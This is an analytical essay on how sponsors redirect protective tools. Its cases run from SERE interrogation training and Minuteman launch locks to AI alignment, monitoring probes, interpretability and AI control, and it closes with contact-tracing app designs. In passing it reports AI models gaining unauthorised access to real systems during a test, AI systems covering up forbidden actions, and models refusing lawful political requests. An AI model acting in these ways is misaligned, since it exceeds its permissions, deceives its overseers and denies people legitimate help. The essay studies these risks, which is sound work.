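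About a week later, on 1 August, the Justice Department issued two legal opinions. One defined torture very narrowly, and the other assessed specific methods that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to use on prisoners. Jay Bybee, who signed both, told the Senate committee that an assessment of the psychological effects of resistance training had informed the second. That opinion therefore drew partly on evidence about volunteers who, unlike the prisoners, could stop the exercise at any time.

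The agency in charge of SERE did more than answer requests. Its senior psychologist, Bruce Jessen, circulated a draft plan for exploiting detainees in April 2002, and its chief of staff wrote that it would "continue to offer exploitation assistance". The people who build and maintain a protective tool may therefore welcome its use for the opposite purpose, especially if this makes their small organisation more important.

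In September 2002, SERE instructors trained interrogators from the US prison at Guantánamo Bay. The following month, the interrogators' commander asked permission to use 18 techniques, several of them similar to those in the training. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps all raised legal concerns. Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began a full review but was told to stop. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 15 of the techniques on 2 December, apparently without written guidance on how to apply them. According to a draft procedure at Guantánamo, the methods SERE schools used to "break" students "can be used to break real detainees during interrogation".

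Rumsfeld withdrew his approval after the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, threatened to sign a memo setting out his legal objections. By then, the reversal had become function creep, because other units had begun to copy the methods. The Senate committee found SERE techniques in interrogation policies in Afghanistan and Iraq, where one special forces unit adopted a policy written for Afghanistan. The agency also sent a team to Iraq to give what the committee calls "offensive" SERE training, and members of the team took part in an interrogation.

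### The CIA's contractors

The CIA hired two psychologists who had worked at the Air Force's SERE school. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), neither had any experience as an interrogator or specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda. They drew up the list of "enhanced interrogation techniques" and used them on some of the CIA's most important detainees. They also judged whether detainees, including some they had interrogated themselves, were psychologically fit for the techniques to continue.

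In 2005 they formed a company to do this work. Its main contract could have been worth more than $180 million, but the CIA ended it in 2009, by which time the company had received $81 million. The CIA also agreed to protect the company from legal liability and has paid more than $1 million under that agreement. HuffPost's *Architects Of CIA Torture Program Raked In $81 Million, Report Reveals* identifies the two men as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen and reports that they also received $1.5 million and $1.1 million as individuals.

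Mitchell called the Senate report "not balanced" and would not confirm that he was one of the psychologists it described. In a 2007 statement quoted in PBS's *How the CIA Outsourced Torture*, the two men said their advice and actions had been "legal and ethical" and that they opposed torture.

The CIA maintained that the methods had saved lives. The committee examined 20 of the agency's main examples and found every one wrong in some fundamental respect. Of the 39 detainees known to have undergone the methods, seven produced no intelligence, and several others invented information. Much of this was predictable, since the training drew on methods that had produced false confessions in Korea, and the CIA had once told Congress that inhumane techniques "will probably result in false answers".

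In January 2009, President Obama issued an executive order limiting interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, warned in her foreword to the study that a later president could reverse the order "with the stroke of a pen".

### How the psychologists' association responded

Psychologists at SERE schools watch the instructors for what their profession calls behavioral drift, the tendency of people with complete control over others to treat them more and more harshly. Psychologists who supported interrogations later argued that they should be present for the same reason.

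The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for US psychologists, set up a task force on the subject in 2005. Most members came from the Defense Department. One of them, Morgan Banks, was the Army's senior SERE psychologist and had already helped draft the Army's policy. The task force adopted his formula that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical and effective".

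The formula's last word, "effective", gave psychologists conflicting duties. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) points out that they had to restrain the interrogator and also help the interrogator get results. Nobody at a SERE school needs information from the student, but commanders at Guantánamo urgently wanted intelligence. A psychologist who called a halt there would have had to rely on personal judgement, because the guidelines listed no forbidden techniques. The task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring safety, but it chose not to.

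Three members from outside the Defense Department wanted stricter rules. One of them, Michael Wessells, argued for using the Geneva Conventions' definitions and naming the unacceptable techniques. The association's ethics director promised to cover the details in a later book of examples. Wessells remembers him saying it would take four to six months. Six months later nothing had happened, and Wessells resigned from the task force.

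After years of criticism, the association's board hired a team of lawyers, Hoffman and colleagues, who reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose, mainly to win the department's favour. They found no evidence that the association's officials knew about the CIA's programme, but thought these officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out more.

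In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 156 to 1 to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations. Under the resolution, quoted in the association's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015), psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" these interrogations. They also may not advise on conditions of confinement that might help an interrogation.

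The new rule led General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo, to withdraw psychologists from many activities involving detainees, as Risen (2016) reported in *U.S. curbs psychologists at Guantanamo*. The Defense Department then asked the association to lift the ban because the ban might make psychologists harder to recruit, according to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. In 2018 the association's council voted 105 to 57 against a proposal that, as The Intercept (2018) reported, would have let military psychologists return to Guantánamo. The ban therefore held for at least its first three years despite the Defense Department's open opposition, which is better evidence of effectiveness than most professional rules have.

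But it came late, since the CIA had last used its enhanced techniques in 2007. A ban by one profession also leaves the sponsor free to turn to another. Psychiatrists had taken a stricter position on interrogations than psychologists, and according to Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations*, the Pentagon responded by announcing it would seek advice from psychologists instead.

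Some of the psychologists the review criticised dispute its account and sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief that June supporting the defendants' request for a rehearing. The psychologists say the review ignored Defense Department policies that had prohibited abusive techniques by 2005, as BuzzFeed News' *In A Shocking Vote, Psychologists Reject Plan To Allow Work* reports. If they are right, the loose guidelines may have done less harm than the review suggests, but the guidelines would still have depended entirely on the department's own rules, which it could change.

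### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until its crew enters the right code, and the crew should receive the code only with an authorised order. The lock is meant to stop a thief, an ally or a rogue officer from using a weapon they already have.

For a few years after 1945, the United States instead kept its atomic bombs in civilian custody. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, found that officials defended this arrangement rigidly at first but relaxed it "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew and the military wanted faster access. The armed forces later stationed nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, including some for allied forces to use in a war. A government worried about losing control of these weapons could have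 brought them home, but locks made it easier to leave them there.

Whether this counts as risk compensation depends on what you think of the deployment. People who believed the weapons kept the peace could see the locks as making a necessary deployment safer. Opponents could complain that the locks had removed one of their best arguments. A lock's designer could have predicted both reactions by asking what the government would have to do without it.

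The Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States, shows how a sponsor can make a safeguard useless. The missiles were locked so that they would ignore the crew's launch keys until someone dialled the right code into a panel in the launch centre. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who became a nuclear policy researcher, writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, had quietly set every code to zeros because it worried that codes might delay a launch in wartime. The former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had believed that the locks worked, and asked "Who the hell authorized that?" when Blair told him about the zeros in January 2004.

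In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code wheels "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist had the crew turn a switch from its normal position to "enable", but included no step for entering a code. A checklist from March 1978 does include one.

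The Strategic Air Command replaced the panels in 1977. According to its official history for that year, which Blair quotes, one aim was to remove the enabling code from the launch centre, so that the crew would have to wait for it to arrive with an order. This is strong evidence for Blair's main point that the crew already had everything it needed to unlock the missiles, whether or not eight zeros count as a code. Crew members still had to turn their launch keys, so the zeros did not allow just anyone to fire a missile, but the lock failed as a barrier against the crew itself until 1977.

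The command fixed the lock because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so to make this bearable, the command decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons, and a working lock could make up for the loss. The lock began to work once it was useful to the sponsor, but the weaker two-person rule offset part of the safety it added.

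Before 1977, an inspector could have tested the launch locks by asking a crew to prepare a simulated launch without sending them a code. Checking only that each launch centre had a lock would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Whom to ask, and when to ask again

People who worked close to these tools often understood what was happening before senior officials did. Every Minuteman crew knew about the zeros, but McNamara was still unaware of them in 2004. At Guantánamo, the deputy commander of a criminal investigation team pointed out that SERE techniques existed to harden people against questioning, and that there was little reason to expect them to produce reliable information in interrogations. A builder should put the questions in the table to likely operators as well as to the officials who commission the tool, because operators know which steps slow them down and which rules their colleagues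 already ignore.

A tool may still be worth building when the answer is worrying. Soldiers who may face capture are probably better off with resistance training, and a miner with a Davy lamp was safer than one with a candle in the same gas. The builder can rank the risks by how much the sponsor stands to gain from each. Coal from an idle pit was worth a great deal to its owner, and a missile crew that did not need to wait for a code was valuable to a command preparing for a sudden war.

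The ranking can change quickly. Pentagon lawyers requested SERE material in December 2001, and the Senate Armed Services Committee knew of no earlier request like it. An instructor who asked in 2000 who might want to use the course against prisoners could reasonably have answered that nobody in the US government did. The September 2001 attacks changed that within three months, so a builder needs to repeat the check after any shock that gives the sponsor reasons to use the tool differently.

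## What AI safety tools could be turned to

Sponsors could redirect AI safety tools by the same five routes as mine lamps and missile locks, but the evidence varies widely by tool. China already restricts political speech with the methods that teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Most worries about interpretability and AI control are still predictions.

| Tool | Likeliest route | On record | Still conjecture |
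|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and output filters | Function creep, from dangerous requests to political ones | China requires chatbots to refuse political prompts | Large-scale manipulation of opinion that nobody notices |
| Monitoring tools | Function creep, from AI agents to people | An AI company scans its users' requests for signs of cyberattacks | Employers or police turning agent monitors on staff or dissidents |
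| Interpretability tools | Reversal, when a method for making models honest makes them deceptive | Companies use the tools in commercial products | A company secretly steering a model against its users |
| AI control | Risk compensation, when safeguards make a dangerous system seem acceptable | Models running without their usual safeguards reached the internet from a faulty test environment | Companies deploying systems they would otherwise have held back |

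### Alignment methods as a censor's toolkit

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, and the methods work whoever those people are. Ball and Hackemann (2026) therefore argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors.

A developer can shape a language model at three stages. Before training, it can filter the text the model will learn from. After this initial training, it can adjust the model's behaviour, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the language model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Once the language model is in use, the developer can give it hidden instructions,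 called a system prompt, and run filters that block some requests and answers. Ball and Hackemann compare what a censor would need at each stage.

| | Filtering the training text | Adjusting the trained model | Run-time instructions and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned | The running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
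| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Only a rich developer can remove a subject from the training text, but the resulting model cannot discuss that subject unless somebody supplies the information later. A system prompt is much easier to change, but the change is just as easy to reverse.

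China provides evidence at all three stages. Since August 2023 its rules have required AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and banned content that threatens national unity or social stability. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese companies filter "problematic" material out of their training data. The internet regulator reportedly makes each company prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. These figures come from a 2024 publication by Lin, so the requirements may have changed since. At run time, *Financial Times* journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

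Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never chose it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has so much influence over the text available for training.

Ball and Hackemann's main example from a private company is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, including some on left-wing violence, and Grok's answers soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. Ball and Hackemann say that somebody also deliberately realigned Grok to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, although xAI blamed this on an unauthorised change to the prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. The case shows that a provider can easily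 change a chatbot's politics but may predict the result poorly.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, makes such changes easier still because it replaces much of the human feedback with a written list of principles. A censor would only have to write a different list. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) quotes a warning from the method's inventors that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

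It is harder to say how much these methods add to a censor's power. China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, and it can block foreign models. Alignment training makes it possible to build a chatbot that is useful for most purposes but avoids a few subjects. Without it, a government might have to choose between banning chatbots and tolerating their output. Once the inventors of RLHF had published the method, they could do little to prevent this use, because they had no service to withdraw or customers to refuse.

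### Telling censorship from moderation

Every aligned chatbot refuses some requests, so a refusal alone does not prove misuse. Ball and Hackemann count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

The human-rights test works well for a chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It works less well for hate speech, because societies disagree about where free speech ends. The private-interests test could cover a lot of ordinary business conduct. A company that quietly trains its chatbot to favour its own products serves itself at its users' expense, but few people would call that censorship. The most practical part of the definition is whether users can see and challenge the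 rule, because an outsider can check that without first deciding what the rule should be.

Another check is to change who a request is about and keep everything else the same. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government, which made 216 prompts. The table shows how often models refused.

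| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from US developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

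A rule against dangerous content should not depend so heavily on which government the user wants to petition. But the American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. They may have treated organising there as riskier for the user, and some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause. The experiment can't separate the effects of regulation, training data and developers' caution. Liu and colleagues compared refusals across a broader range of political and other harmful requests and found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models.

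The Chinese models' refusals still resemble state censorship. Earlier research found that Chinese censors mainly suppress posts that could help people organise, while tolerating much criticism. The models likewise refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising people, compared with 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government.

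They were also less selective than the human censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could tell criticism from organising about 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the same requests. The models probably refuse criticism anyway because a developer faces punishment for allowing too much and little penalty for blocking too much. If so, function creep can happen without a government order, because a cautious company extends the ban itself.

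Counting refusals can miss censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked answers on Wikipedia topics from July to September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the time in English, but the subjects DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals also understate censorship in Chinese, because 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in that language avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English.

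### How human feedback became a commercial technology

RLHF began partly as safety research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he wanted a basic method for training AI on human judgements, so that researchers could then work on the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge.

The first project succeeded in 2017. A larger OpenAI team finished applying RLHF to language models in 2019, and a follow-up brought the method close to production quality. Some of the researchers then began using it in products. In late 2022 OpenAI released a language model trained with RLHF, followed days later by ChatGPT. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

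One critic in the debate argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI. On this view, safety researchers had helped speed up the race they were worried about. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and open to everyone, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He also guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later.

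The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI's models improved in other ways between 2020 and 2022, so comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which often behaved badly and which one outsider guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. If that guess is right, RLHF was worth more commercially than Christiano allowed.

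The OpenAI team that built RLHF also prepared it for use in products, so OpenAI did not strictly redirect it. But a sponsor has a strong reason to adopt a safety method that also makes its product more useful, and it may then build and sell more of the systems that worried the researchers. As OpenAI employees, the team had little power to make the use of RLHF depend on further safety work.

### Watching agents and watching people

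A monitor for AI agents reads their instructions, messages and actions, and much of this comes from people. When an employee asks an agent to search a shared folder, the log records what the employee asked for and when. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee what agents do on its own systems. Any business that keeps detailed logs to oversee agents could also use them to look for slow or disgruntled staff.

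Turning a monitor for AI agents into a monitor for staff may take only a new list of things to flag and a new recipient for the alerts. An agent monitor can stop an attempt to delete files without identifying anybody, but a staff monitor has to identify the person whose conduct it flags, and that person may lose pay or a job over a false alarm.

Google already uses a technique from interpretability research to monitor people who use its Gemini models. The technique relies on *probes*, small programs that read a model's activations as it processes a request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), and Google has deployed such probes.

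The simplest kind of probe gives a request the score

score = (1/*n*) Σ **w** · **x**ⱼ

where *n* is the number of word fragments in the request, **x**ⱼ is the list of activations for fragment *j*, and **w** is a list of learned weights. The system flags the request if the score passes a threshold. The weights depend on which examples the developer labels as attacks, and the threshold determines how many innocent people the system flags. A developer could train the same kind of probe on examples of political criticism.

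Mistakes are likely because a criminal's question about a software flaw can look much like a defender's. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms the most weight when they set the threshold. Their system also passes uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model.

Cost used to limit this kind of surveillance. Checking every request with a second language model can double the expense of running a chatbot. A probe reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues got similar accuracy from probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *GateWatch* (2026) presents another system of probes and predicts that companies will run many of them alongside each model. Once a company has set this up, adding one more forbidden subject costs very little.

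Google built its probes to catch misuse, so using them on people does not redirect them. The best-documented surveillance case of 2025 did not involve a redirected safety tool either, because the operators used a general chatbot as a programming assistant. That February, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug software for monitoring social media. The software was meant to find human rights protests and pass the results to the Chinese authorities (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*).

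The case also supports monitoring users, because OpenAI could ban the accounts only after seeing what they were doing. Nobody appears to have documented an employer or a police force using an agent monitor on people. Outsiders would find such use hard to detect, since the employer would hold both the software and the logs.

### Reading and changing a model's internals

Interpretability tools are moving from research into everyday operations. Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what the models write may miss signs of trouble.

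Other companies use the same methods commercially. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a system for running interpretability tools alongside language models, cites a project in which the interpretability company Goodfire helped the Japanese retailer Rakuten detect personal data. A company can use such a detector to protect customers by finding and removing their names and addresses, but a less scrupulous one could use it to collect those details.

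Interpretability can also be used to change a model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses it to examine training data and shape what a model learns from it. A more direct method, *representation engineering*, finds the pattern of activations associated with a trait such as honesty and strengthens it while the model runs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the same method can make a model less honest. A company could in principle use it to make a chatbot more flattering, or less candid about the company's products.

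Using representation engineering to slant a chatbot would reverse its purpose as a safety tool, much as interrogators turned lessons in resisting abuse into methods of abuse. This is possible, but no case has yet been well documented. The method requires access to a model's activations, so ordinary customers of a hosted chatbot can't use it, but the developer and anyone with a copy of the weights can. The sponsors who pay for most of the research are therefore the people best placed to misuse it. Companies can already slant a chatbot with a system prompt, which is cheaper, so they may have little reason to use representation engineering unless they want a change that is harder to spot.

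### Control and the decision to deploy

AI control looks less dangerous in this respect, because it limits what an AI system can do without making the system better at following orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list AI control among the methods that could reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The main worry is risk compensation. A company that cannot tell whether a powerful AI system shares its goals could hold the system back until it knows more. Good monitoring and strict limits on access also let it deploy the system without trusting it. The company then earns the revenue, while other people bear part of the harm if the safeguards fail. Mine owners were in much the same position when the Davy safety lamp let them reopen gassy pits.

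Whether the argument works depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Control makes a dangerous deployment possible if the company would have waited without it, but only makes the deployment safer if competition would have pushed the company to deploy anyway. Companies seldom reveal which systems they would have held back, so outsiders can rarely tell which case applies. Safeguards could also do harm by seeming better than they are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that alignment methods that work most of the time may have this effect by making people less careful.

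Three incidents in 2026 show how much can depend on one barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. They relied on another company's test environment to keep the models off the internet, but it was misconfigured. Turning off the safeguards was reasonable only as long as that environment worked. The incidents happened during tests, so they do not show that control persuades companies to sell more dangerous products.

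As with the Davy lamp, a safeguard that lowers the accident rate may not reduce total harm. If it halves the chance of a serious accident per task, and companies respond by giving AI agents ten times as many tasks, the expected number of serious accidents rises fivefold.

### Safety claims and military AI

A sponsor can also use a tool's reputation. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened its meaning, and that this helps justify risky military systems.

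In older fields, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that limit. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 per million people a year, with a much lower target. An engineer's *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific setting.

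AI companies also write documents called safety cases. These may claim that a model will not try to undermine its safeguards or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but not state what probability of failure is acceptable or exactly where the model will be used. A general test of a chatbot is also weak evidence of whether it can help select military targets. Officials who see familiar terms may conclude that the system meets the standards they associate with those terms, when, according to Khlaaf and West, it has only "a veneer of safety".

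They see the same weakness in Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group meant to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. It examined the models' general capabilities, and the department then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". If this approach replaces proper safety engineering, the result is hollowing out. The documents would still exist, as the locks on Minuteman missiles did, but would not stop an unsafe system from entering service.

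The difference in terminology is real, and someone who builds an AI evaluation should expect a sponsor to cite it for settings it never covered. The consequences are less certain, because Khlaaf and West's claim that misleading terms "can lead to approval" of unsafe systems is a prediction about how officials will behave. They also treat a model undermining its own safeguards as speculation. That view was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, since Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Claims about this danger also need the numbers and defined setting that Khlaaf and West demand.

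### The alignment trap

Critics of alignment research raise a broader objection, sometimes called the *alignment trap*. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. If obedient AI systems took over much of this work, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. Researchers who make AI easier to control could therefore remove one of the oldest limits on power.

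Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is better than people at almost all intellectual work. An AGI with the wrong goals might take power for itself, while one that faithfully serves a single group might help that group dominate everyone else. Making an AGI more obedient reduces the first danger but may increase the second.

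Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is inevitable. A developer could in principle align an AGI with the interests of everyone it might affect, but in practice whoever holds the weights can retrain it for another purpose. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that the systems let people correct them. This allows a responsible operator to repair bad goals, but it also allows a malicious one to install them. They conclude that several influential alignment methods probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the question "necessarily speculative".

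One reply is that a powerful AI nobody controls would hold power itself rather than leave it with the public, and its goals might suit nobody. The tools also prevent harm that is already happening. Ball and Hackemann, who do not want alignment research to stop, cite reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the danger that criminals will use unprotected models. The unauthorised access in 2026 shows what capable models may do when safeguards are off and a barrier fails.

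Ball and Hackemann also consider a libertarian case for stopping. Perhaps adults should be able to ask a chatbot for anything, since nobody expects a word processor to check documents for dangerous content. The comparison is weak, because a word processor does not give users knowledge they lack or carry out a plan.

Withholding a safety tool can also leave sponsors using a less safe system. This is most likely when the tool has an obvious commercial use. Christiano argues that companies would have developed RLHF sooner or later, so refusing to work on it would at most have delayed it. A researcher has more influence over a method that few others are working on and that a censor would value more than an ordinary business would. For example, most chatbot users would lose nothing they need if a researcher declined to build a cheap and accurate detector of political criticism.

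## Limits built into the tool

A builder of a risky tool can leave out the parts that an unwanted use would need. A system that never collects names cannot supply them to the police, even if a later government orders it to. Other design choices only make the tool harder to redirect, for instance because the sponsor would have to write new software or persuade millions of people to install it. How well a built-in limit holds depends on who can change the design and what the sponsor can get elsewhere.

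In 2020 many governments wanted a phone app to warn people who had been close to somebody infected with Covid-19. Most European apps, and Singapore's, used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Some governments chose a design that gave a central server a list of an infected person's contacts, and others chose one that did not, which allows an unusually good comparison.

### Contact tracing without a list of contacts

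A group of mostly European academics designed DP-3T, the best-known privacy-preserving contact-tracing system. They wanted technical limits to stop anyone from expanding its purpose after the crisis (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020, *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*).

1. Each phone picks a random secret number, called a seed, and replaces it every day using the rule SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁). SKₜ is the seed for day *t*, and H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.
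2. The phone uses the day's seed to generate a set of random-looking codes and broadcasts each one for a short time. If the code changes every 15 minutes, the phone needs 96 a day. A stranger who picks up two of them cannot tell that they came from the same phone.
3. Nearby phones store the codes they receive, with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They delete these records after 14 days.
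4. If the owner tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload, and the phone sends the server its seed for the first infectious day. The phone then picks a new random seed, so that nobody can use the old one to follow its owner.
5. Other phones download the seeds of infected people, regenerate their codes and look for matches in their own records. A phone that finds enough close contact warns its owner.

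The server holds seeds from infected people but no record of whom they met. Since H cannot be reversed, a seed reveals nothing about the days before its owner became infectious. Troncoso and colleagues concluded that the design would protect users' privacy even if somebody seized the server.

The protection had gaps. Someone who had collected codes at many places could use a published seed to trace an infected person's movements during the infectious period. A more private version gave every code its own seed but required phones to download more data. An investigator with two people's phones could probably also check whether one had recorded the other's codes, though searching phones one by one is much harder than searching a database.

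In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a similar system for their phones, and health authorities could build national apps on it. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020), each phone would generate a new key every 24 hours, change its code about every 15 minutes, and process codes from other phones "exclusively on device".

### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore had released its own app, TraceTogether, that March. Phones exchanged and stored changing codes, much as in DP-3T, but a government server generated the codes from each user's permanent identifier and could convert them back to that identifier.

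| | DP-3T, Apple and Google | TraceTogether |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates the codes | Each phone | The government's server |
| What an infected user uploads | Keys to their own codes | The codes of people they met |
| Who finds the contacts | Each contact's phone | The server |
| Who can turn stored codes into names | Nobody centrally | The government |

In May 2020 Troncoso and colleagues pointed out that police with access to such a server's keys could identify people from their codes. The following month, the minister in charge of TraceTogether told parliament that its data "is only used for contact tracing", as *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2020) records. The app had just begun registering users' national identity numbers as well as their phone numbers.

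On 4 January 2021 another minister disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let the police order anyone to produce data, and it made no exception for TraceTogether. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan explained the earlier assurance by saying, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC". A builder could have found this problem by asking a lawyer which existing powers applied to the data. The same police order would have yielded much less from a DP-3T user, because the government had no key for turning that system's codes into names.

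Parliament took up an urgent bill in February 2021. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the bill limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping and rape. The limits overrode any other law, and officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The government also had to delete the data after the pandemic. The law restricted police more than the procedure code did, but less than the original assurance, which had allowed no police use.

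Some members of parliament immediately asked the government to add more offences to the list. Tan (2021) told them in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the government would not. Tan also said that the police had requested TraceTogether data only once, over a murder in May 2020, and had got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) reported that the police did not access the data between February and August 2021. The government shut the system down in early 2024 and deleted the data, except for records connected to a murder in May 2020. The police will keep those records indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

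The minister's assurance failed as a safeguard because it did not change the law. The 2021 limits apparently held, but this is weak evidence that they were effective, since the police had asked for the data only once before.

### What privacy cost the health agencies

A system that hides people's contacts from the police also hides them from contact tracers. Finland's national app used the Apple and Google system. In *Implementing and Maintaining a SARS-CoV-2 Exposure Notification Application for Mobile Phones*, Pihlajamäki, Wickström and colleagues (2023) report that some health professionals were disappointed that the app gave them no information for their tracing work. The agency also struggled to find out whether the app was reducing infections. Pihlajamäki and colleagues recommend that future apps at least collect total counts of the warnings they generate.

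*Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* notes that governments also could not analyse where and when exposures happened or which groups they affected. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) explains that some public health officials wanted a central system so that staff could filter out false alarms, such as those caused by Bluetooth signals passing through a wall.

Singapore's government said TraceTogether and its other digital tools had cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. Australia's app was based on Singapore's design and also used a central server, but in the state of Victoria it found no contacts between April and July 2020 that human tracers had missed, according to *Governing digital crisis responses*.

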